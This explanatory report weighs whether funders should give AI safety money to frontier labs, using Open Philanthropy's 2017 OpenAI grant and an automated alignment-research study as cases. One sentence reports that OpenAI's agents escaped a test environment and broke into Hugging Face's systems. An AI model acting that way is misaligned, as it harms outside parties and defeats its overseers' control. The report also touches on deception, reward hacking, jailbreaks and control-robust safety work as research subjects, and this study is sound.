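# Should funders delegate AI safety research spending to frontier AI labs?

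## The funder's problem and the routes the money can take

A small foundation has $10 million to spend on AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Its staff are a director, an accountant and two programme officers with backgrounds in public health. None of them can tell a strong machine-learning proposal from a weak one, so the foundation has to rely on somebody who can. Many of the best-informed people work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general AI models. These labs also sell the systems whose dangers the research would examine. That gives them a conflict of interest, because their financial stake could sway their decisions or findings.

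The foundation is hypothetical, but its position is common. A funder is any foundation, individual donor or government body that decides where research money goes, and many funders ask for help with that decision. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, reported in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was advising over 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety and security.

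### What the money pays for, and why it is hard to judge

Safety research covers several kinds of work. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research examines the inside of a trained model to find out how it produces its outputs. Other researchers build tests for dangerous abilities, such as Cybench, a test of hacking skill that Percy Liang at Stanford University created with support from Coefficient Giving. Cybench is now regularly used to check frontier models before release. Redwood Research, an independent group, works on safety procedures that still hold if a model acts to subvert them.

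Suppose a team asks the foundation for $2 million to find out whether AI models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. A competent reviewer would want to know whether the experiment can separate that effect from ordinary variation, whether somebody has already published the answer, and whether a result on a small model would carry over to the largest commercial ones. The reviewer would also ask whether a lab is about to run the same study, and whether the method could help developers make their models more capable. A programme officer from public health could not answer any of these questions from the application alone.

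Track records help AI safety funders less than they help funders in other fields. A funder of malaria nets can count the nets delivered and, later, the deaths from malaria. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms AI safety funders worry about may appear only in the future, which limits feedback on which strategies work. Until then, a funder has to rely on other experts' opinions of a result, and needs some expertise to know which experts to believe.

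Some of the relevant facts are also private. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. An outside reviewer may not know, for example, that a lab tried an approach last year and dropped it.

Funders also have many applications to read. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online grants platform, one new programme with $1 million to give away received 581 applications and funded 33. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main limit on its work, although it has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams by Manifund's count. It has also made mistakes despite its experience. In 2025 it admitted that it had been slow to act on its own view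 that progress in AI was making technical safety work more valuable.

### Six routes for the money

Delegation means letting another party decide how to spend the funder's money, within limits that the funder sets. The loosest form is general support, a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) made such a grant to OpenAI in 2017. A frontier lab's mission includes building more capable models, so general support may fund that work.

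The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on a named purpose, such as the work of a lab's safety team. Manifund's profiles of the main funders mention no such grant to a frontier lab. As a hypothetical example, the foundation could give Anthropic its $10 million for interpretability research only. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, put the full cost of a safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI at roughly $600,000 a year. That estimate is rough and probably low by now, but it implies that the grant would pay for about 16 researchers for a year.

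But Anthropic may have planned to employ those 16 people anyway. If so, it can accept the grant, take the same amount of its own money out of the interpretability budget and spend it on something else. Economists call this ability to offset a grant fungibility. The foundation wants additionality, meaning research that would not have happened without the grant. In this case there is none, even though every dollar went where the contract required.

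A lab, or several labs acting together, can also pass the funder's money on to recipients they choose, which is called regranting. The nearest example is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a pool of over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropic partners, and a round of grants that drew more than 100 proposals. An outside organisation administered the fund at first, and the Forum has managed it directly since 2025.

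"Delegating to a lab" can mean general support, a restricted grant or regranting, and a funder needs to know which one is on offer. General support can pay for the work that worries the funder. A restricted grant can leave the total amount of safety research unchanged. With regranting, the lab passes the money to outside researchers, so it cannot pay for the lab's own products, but the lab may reject proposals whose results would embarrass it or delay a launch. The funder would have trouble noticing this because it never reads the rejected applications.

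Some funders might buy a lab's shares instead, hoping to gain influence. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) recounts that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Later investors will get very little influence. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so $10 million would buy less than 0.001% of the company. The votes would also count for little, because a trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that the founders also direct a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters.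 A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concludes that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run.

Shares in any listed lab have two further drawbacks. A buyer on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company, so the purchase funds no research. The buyer also gains a stake in the lab's profits, and so takes on the same conflict of interest that made labs a doubtful choice. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving by default donates the equity from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that its AI policy funding stays independent of how those companies perform.

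A funder can also delegate to an intermediary, an expert grant-maker that selects projects for other funders and, unlike a frontier lab, does not sell AI models. Coefficient Giving acts as an intermediary alongside its own giving. It offers donors of $250,000 a year or more a portfolio of recommended grants suited to their interests, and helps them evaluate opportunities they have found.

The remaining route is a direct grant to independent researchers, meaning people or groups outside the frontier labs whose pay and publication do not depend on one. FAR.AI, one such group, secured over $30 million in commitments from several funders during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). With direct grants, the foundation still has to choose whom to fund, which was its original problem. Coefficient Giving recently gave $10 million, as much as the foundation's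 entire budget, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. A funder with specialists on its staff can judge a proposal that quickly, but without them the foundation would be guessing.

### Who chooses and who does the work

The six routes mix two separate decisions: who should choose the projects, and who should carry them out.

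| Route | Who chooses the projects | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| General support to a lab | The lab | The lab |
| Restricted grant to a lab's safety team | The lab, within a purpose that the funder names | The lab |
| Regranting through a lab | The lab | Outside researchers |
| Buying a lab's shares | The lab | The lab, if the money reaches it |
| Intermediary | The intermediary | Usually independent researchers |
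| Direct grants | The funder | Independent researchers |

An argument that settles one of these decisions may not bear on the other. If some experiments need access to a model that a lab has not released, that is a reason to do them inside the lab, but it doesn't give the lab a special claim to decide which experiments to fund. An intermediary could pick the project and write a restricted grant for it. If lab staff know better than anyone which problems will matter next year, that is a reason to ask for their advice, and perhaps even to let them choose, but university researchers could still do the work and publish it without the lab's permission.

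Labs have begun to separate the two. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic and OpenAI also back the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's table of funders, the best available count for the whole field, adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

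Both totals are estimates, and the one for 2026 is partly a forecast. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds an organisation that then makes its own grants. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Both totals also include policy work and training, so the amount for research alone is smaller.

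The growth in AI safety funding is recent. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, and puts Open Philanthropy's share in 2023 at about $46 million. Most of the new money comes from established funders. According to the July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. That could change. NPR reports that Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible surge in new donations, though it does not know their size or timing. If lab employees become donors on that scale, many of the field's new funders will have a conflict of interest of their own.

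The labs' safety spending is much harder to establish. The 2025 overview contains a guess of $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, calculated by multiplying assumed team sizes by assumed salaries and doubling the result. That figure is now out of date. A better clue is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute (the processing power it uses to build and study models) in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This estimate covers one week at one company, and the company decided what counted as safety.

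Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of that had gone to research and the July week was typical, safety compute would have cost about $540 million in those six months, which is a rough ceiling. The true figure must be well below this because much of the computing serves paying customers. But even a third of that $540 million would put Anthropic's yearly spending on safety compute, which excludes salaries, about level with the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

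Other attempts to measure the labs' effort are weaker. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the labs' publications, and its author doubts that the result reveals much about that effort. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing to argue that safety roles receive a tiny fraction of what goes into making the systems more powerful. The 6% figure also suggests that safety's share is small.

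Anthropic's revenue is better documented because the company had to disclose it in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Daily Sabah, citing the filing, reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first six months of 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, citing Bloomberg. For the whole generative AI industry, Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an outside estimate of about $175 billion a year, based on the rate in June 2026. Epoch AI also cautions against comparing OpenAI's revenue directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only the share it receives.

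At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. That is about a third of the funding FAR.AI secured in 2025.

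## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented case of a safety funder paying a frontier lab is Open Philanthropy's 2017 general support grant to OpenAI. Under the terms set out that March, OpenAI would get $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, and the grant could pay for that too.

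OpenAI was then a nonprofit a little over a year old with no shareholders, so its conflict of interest was weaker than that of a frontier lab today. The grant was large for both sides. Karnofsky said in an interview that Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to $200 million a year (Wiblin and Harris, *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, 2018), so OpenAI's $10 million a year was 5% to 10% of the total. It was also about a fifth of the $51 million that OpenAI's nonprofit spent in 2018 (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026).

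OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. A grant restricted to safety work therefore seems to have been possible, but Open Philanthropy chose the broader one.

### Why the funder wanted a partnership

Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good on its own, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". The grant is only partly an example of delegation, because OpenAI decided how to spend the $30 million but Open Philanthropy hoped to gain a say in how OpenAI handled safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, close study of future policy problems, and good basic research.

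Open Philanthropy made the grant because it wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Such an organisation could give safety researchers a good place to work and lead other AI researchers to take their concerns seriously. Open Philanthropy also expected a close relationship to teach it more about AI, which would help it choose its other grants.

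Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by arguing that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, work on its risks would be especially important, and OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also found it hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would be useful in more possible futures than any single line of research.

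When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to be kept secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement and described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values. It still expected further disagreements, and it considered the difference in outlook a reason for the partnership because each side might learn from the other.

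### Advisers who worked for the recipient

Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the right organisations rested largely on the opinions of its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all these ties when it explained the grant. It said it had also talked to several other organisations, including safety groups and AI labs, but did not name them.

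Amodei and Christiano knew OpenAI far better than an outside reviewer could, and the view that it would become important proved correct. Their opinions were still weak as independent evidence. People tend to work at places they already think are important, so an employee's high opinion of his employer adds little to the fact that he took the job. Both men also worked for an organisation that stood to gain $30 million. These problems would exist even if both men were acting in good faith. Karnofsky described a related danger in his 2018 interview, saying that people want to stay on a philanthropist's good side, so he could be doing the wrong thing and never hear about it.

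Open Philanthropy later had a formal procedure for such cases. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends and other ties that overlap with their work. The legal team then decides how to handle each serious conflict, and can bring in an independent reviewer, take the person off the grant, or require them to tell the other approvers. In its account of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy mentioned the ties but no independent reviewer.

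Open Philanthropy did use a reviewer for another grant that year. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent group that does theoretical work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that a grant the year before had been only $500,000, partly because the funder had trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's research. A very positive review of one piece of MIRI's work, by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation, changed the funder's mind. At least one of the funder's close advisers had vouched for the reviewer, so the method still depended indirectly on advisers.

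Open Philanthropy gave MIRI an eighth as much as OpenAI but reviewed MIRI's research more rigorously. After the review, it said publicly that it remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's approach. For OpenAI, it mainly considered whether the organisation would be important and whether the partnership would help. It offered no comparable review of OpenAI's safety research. That made sense if influence was the main aim, but it makes the grant poor evidence of how well a lab chooses safety projects.

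In 2016, Open Philanthropy worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI was 60 times the size of the 2016 MIRI grant. When Open Philanthropy explained the OpenAI grant, it did not discuss this risk or the possibility that its money would speed up AI development, though critics soon raised both.

### Did the money matter, or the endorsement?

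Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the seat's low price was a warning sign. Some people had called it a bargain, because $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman thought an organisation that rich would not sell a board seat for so little unless it was also getting something else, which he took to be an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

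In the comments under Hoffman's post, the argument became that the grant was a problem whether or not it made OpenAI much bigger. If the $30 million did, Open Philanthropy had enlarged an organisation that Hoffman believed was increasing the risk from AI. If the money made little difference, Open Philanthropy had obtained its board seat by lending OpenAI its reputation.

Several readers disagreed. One suggested that OpenAI might have gladly given Karnofsky a seat for free, and charged only to make it easier to refuse other groups. Another pointed out that OpenAI had been pledged a billion dollars but did not necessarily have the money yet, and that the three years might be a trial that either side could extend. Some also doubted that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it already had famous founders and could hire the people it wanted. Hoffman answered that the endorsement would have its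 effect later, when new donors saw OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and took that as approval.

The reader was right to doubt the pledges. OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that Elon Musk, one of its founders, had pledged $1 billion. He gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told a jury Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter and stopped during a dispute over the organisation's future. Open Philanthropy's grant was worth $2.5 million a quarter for three years, a total close to Musk's. The grant therefore mattered more to OpenAI than Hoffman's 3% implied, which makes the first half of his dilemma the more serious one.

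OpenAI might still have raised the same amount elsewhere. Defenders of the grant have pointed out that OpenAI already existed and would have carried on without it. One of them, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm earlier. A critic replied that this kind of research is unpredictable and that money buys more attempts at a breakthrough. With less money, OpenAI might have had weaker results to show investors or had to accept worse terms.

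Hoffman's dilemma also leaves out Open Philanthropy's actual argument, that the grant could enlarge OpenAI and still reduce the overall risk if the partnership changed OpenAI enough. The estimates of both effects are guesses. One defender imagined that the grant had made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. Others thought the true speed-up was much larger, or doubted that a bit more focus on alignment would help much at an organisation devoted mainly to making AI more capable.

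The endorsement may have influenced job seekers more than donors. Some later commenters thought the grant had encouraged people worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, where some of them worked on making models more capable. Even a strong supporter of the grant guessed that employees with these concerns had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than the money had. He added that most of them would have worked there without the grant. If he was right on both points, the endorsement caused only a small part of that acceleration.

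### What happened to the board seat

At the end of 2017, Karnofsky had one vote on OpenAI's six-member board. The count comes from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, in which Loeber pieced the membership together from tax filings and archived web pages. That year, the founders were also discussing a for-profit subsidiary. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a plan in which Musk would have filled four seats on its 12-member board and three other founders would have had one each. The plan failed, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

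OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million that year. Open Philanthropy had made its three-year grant to a nonprofit research lab, but before the grant ended, its director, Karnofsky, was helping to govern a group that included a company with investors. There seems to be no public account of how he voted on the change.

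By 2021, several researchers had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, now one of its main competitors. Before leaving, they tried unsuccessfully to get the board to push out Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Willison in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who was by then Karnofsky's wife. If Karnofsky took part in the board's decision, he was ruling on a request from a group that included his own family.

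Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict because of his wife's role at Anthropic. The personal ties that had helped bring the funder and OpenAI together thus led to the funder losing its director. OpenAI removed his name from its website without announcing his departure.

Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board that September. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her as his replacement. A commenter on the timeline objected that the agreement over the seat lasted only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but not forced the board to accept her. If the commenter is right, Karnofsky himself had served for about 18 months with no contractual right to the seat. Toner was a director in her own right, and there is no evidence that she took instructions from Open Philanthropy.

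Three other directors left between January and July 2023, and six remained. On 17 November, Toner and three of the others dismissed Altman. He was back in charge within days, and Toner resigned by the end of the month. Toner (2023) wrote in her resignation statement that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow its work.

She gave more detail the following year, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2024). She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that the four directors had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. She repeated the point about ChatGPT in a video deposition, which jurors saw in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Daily Journal reported that she testified she was used to the board not being informed about things.

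Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, rejected Toner's account. Coinlive reported that they cited an independent review that found AI safety concerns did not make it necessary to replace Altman. At trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and two former OpenAI executives to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports, but those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so a funder cannot learn from the verdict how much the directors knew. Toner and the new directors also each have a reason to defend their own account.

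### Judging the grant by the funder's own questions

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply after three years, when it would decide whether to renew it. It does not appear to have published any of these reviews.

Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by predicting that OpenAI would remain one of the few leading AI research groups. This prediction is the easiest part of the grant to assess, and it was clearly correct. KTVU reports that OpenAI is valued at $852 billion.

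Open Philanthropy also planned to assess how closely it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks of advanced AI. It had described those leaders as sharing its values, a judgement that looks worse in hindsight. Both of Open Philanthropy's advisers at OpenAI had left by the end of 2021, and one had started a rival company. In 2023, a former Open Philanthropy employee helped dismiss OpenAI's chief executive because she no longer believed what he told her.

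The hardest question was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or had changed the funder's own thinking. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but said that OpenAI had also set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He thought it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He said that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions and that this had brought benefits, but he gave no example of a decision he had changed. He also ranked the grant against the funder's others, but the commonly quoted version of that sentence is garbled and could mean that the grant was one of the better ones or somewhere in the middle.

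Other supporters have said, at second hand, that the seat led to good changes which confidentiality agreements keep private. That may be true, since directors do much of their work in private. But outsiders cannot check it, so a funder deciding whether to copy the grant should give it little weight. Some supporters also pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to use 20% of its computing power for alignment over four years. Critics noted that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, which would be a small part of what it used by 2027. Karnofsky had left the board well over a year earlier, and nobody has shown that his work led to the promise.

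A full review of the grant would now be hard to trust, even if somebody wrote one. Karnofsky knows the most about what happened, and he works at Anthropic, according to Wiblin. He has a personal stake in the grant's reputation and a professional stake in how people compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the grant. OpenAI might have raised the same money a few months later, or it might have cut back its research. Its founders already said they were concerned about safety, so they might have hired the same alignment researchers without Karnofsky's encouragement. DeepMind, the other organisation on Open Philanthropy's list, built a safety team without giving the funder a board seat. This suggests that some of OpenAI's safety work would have happened anyway, but only weakly, because DeepMind belonged to Google and differed from OpenAI in many other ways.

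### How much influence a grant can buy

The board seat gave Open Philanthropy access to OpenAI for about four and a half years, at an important time. Karnofsky could raise safety at board meetings and on his visits, and the other leaders had to listen. Open Philanthropy almost certainly had some influence, if influence means being heard.

The grant gave Open Philanthropy little control over OpenAI. Its one director, on a board of six or more, could not decide anything alone, and even four directors acting together in 2023 could not keep Altman out. According to Toner, the board also depended on the chief executive for information and did not always get it. The grant was general support, so Open Philanthropy had no research budget inside OpenAI that it could protect or take away. After three years, it also had no more payments to withhold.

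A funder could ask for better terms, such as a right to name a successor, regular reports on safety work, or payments that depend on those reports. It would need to ask while the lab was young and short of money. The sum Open Philanthropy paid is now less than 0.004% of OpenAI's value.

Some people have since gained access to OpenAI without paying for it. Christiano, one of the two advisers from 2017, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide expertise, and that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He advised the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. It is too early to tell whether he will have more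 effect than Karnofsky did.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, an independent safety group that later gained access to OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside investigators, and The Next Web reports that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The three then took part in a published investigation, which Open Philanthropy's years on OpenAI's board do not seem to have produced. However, OpenAI had invited them and could have chosen not to.

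## The case for giving the money to a frontier lab

Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI in 2017 mainly to gain influence. People now defend the labs' role by arguing that labs can do research others cannot. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often find difficult. OpenAI also thinks safety work should be closely tied to building and releasing models, because developers then find problems early and learn what works in practice.

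The $2 million proposal is to study whether AI models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. A safety researcher at a lab may have run a similar test last month on a model that nobody outside the lab has seen. If the study still looked worthwhile, she could start it on the lab's computers, and if it worked, she could take the result to the team that trains the next model. The hypothetical foundation's staff, and most of the people they might hire, could do none of this.

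### Judging proposals

Labs employ many of the people who run AI safety experiments professionally, and they have internal safety tests that outsiders lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their tests on the other's released models, which outside researchers could also use. OpenAI's tests covered hallucination, scheming and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

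This exercise is good evidence that lab researchers can examine another company's models, but weaker evidence that they would choose well among outside proposals, which is a different skill. OpenAI made its case for the labs while announcing a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund. Although OpenAI has plenty of experts of its own, it left the choice of projects to the institute, explaining that the institute already had a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed.

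### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows both what a lab can add to safety research and how much outsiders could do without one. The three researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, one through its fellowship programme, asked AI agents to find training methods that make other models behave better. They chose ten alignment failures that public tests can already measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

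For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. It then used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the scores and build on each other's work. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code beforehand and blocked any method that used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

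The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model gives honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% after, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of two tests scores 50%, but one that closes 90% on the first and 10% on the second scores only 30%. A method that brings no improvement on one of the tests scores zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

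The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The top method for each failure also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The size of the improvement varied a lot. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, but less than 30% in two later runs on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the human researchers closed 20% of the gap.

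Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Researchers at frontier labs might also have had the time and resources to produce better ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

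On three of the seven failures, no idea proposed by the human researchers scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The scoring was harsh, but these were experienced researchers working in a field they knew. If they often could not predict what would work, a lab employee reading applications may not do much better. The agents also did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 that did not. For problems with good tests, running many experiments may be worth more than having an expert pick the most promising one.

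Many important problems have no good tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some alignment tasks are so hard to check that automated research on them could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would be confident that a model was safe when it was not. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such tasks. Expert judgement is probably most useful for these tasks, so the labs' expertise is a stronger reason to fund them when the research is harder to measure.

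### Unreleased models and large experiments

Most of the study did not need a frontier lab. Customers can pay to use Opus 4.8, anyone can download the small models, and the study's code is public. The study estimates that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of graphics processors. The foundation could easily pay a university to repeat the work.

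One experiment that did need a lab used an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, to correct all ten failures in this early version. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The early model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour after training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

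Outsiders could not have run this experiment because only Anthropic had the early model. It also addressed whether labs can use one model to align a more capable successor, a question they will soon face. The result is preliminary. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, so the two scores are weak evidence of how well aligned the models are overall.

In the same experiment, Sonnet 5 tested a new set of training data every 72 minutes or less on average, and each test meant retraining and auditing a model close to the frontier. Few universities have the computing power for that. Harder problems may need more, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may have to repeat those runs many times.

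But money can also buy computing power outside a lab. The Alignment Project offers some researchers computing access in addition to grants, which are typically between £50,000 and £1 million. A lab's advantage is greatest when an experiment needs the company's own model or would cost more than an outside funder can pay. Even then, the advantage comes from hardware the lab already has. The foundation's $10 million would add only about a tenth of one percent to Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

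### Getting a method into the product

A safety method helps the public only if developers use it. Researchers inside a lab know how it trains its models and which changes its engineers would accept, and they don't have to persuade another organisation to try their ideas.

Petri, the automated audit that Chen and colleagues used, is an example. Anthropic has used it to vet every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*, a post on an anonymous website. In May 2026, Anthropic donated Petri to Meridian Labs, a new nonprofit. An outside group could have written a similar program but had no way to make Anthropic run it before each release.

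Labs also adopt outside tools, such as Cybench, the hacking test from Stanford. A test is probably easier to adopt than a training method because it leaves the model unchanged. The argument from adoption is therefore more convincing for new training methods, but the evidence for it is weaker in that case. Chen and colleagues showed that their approach worked on an early Claude model, but this doesn't show that Anthropic used it in a product.

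### Access without the money

The main reply to all these arguments is that a lab can give outside researchers access, such as a desk, a login or free use of its models, without handling a funder's money.

In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead.

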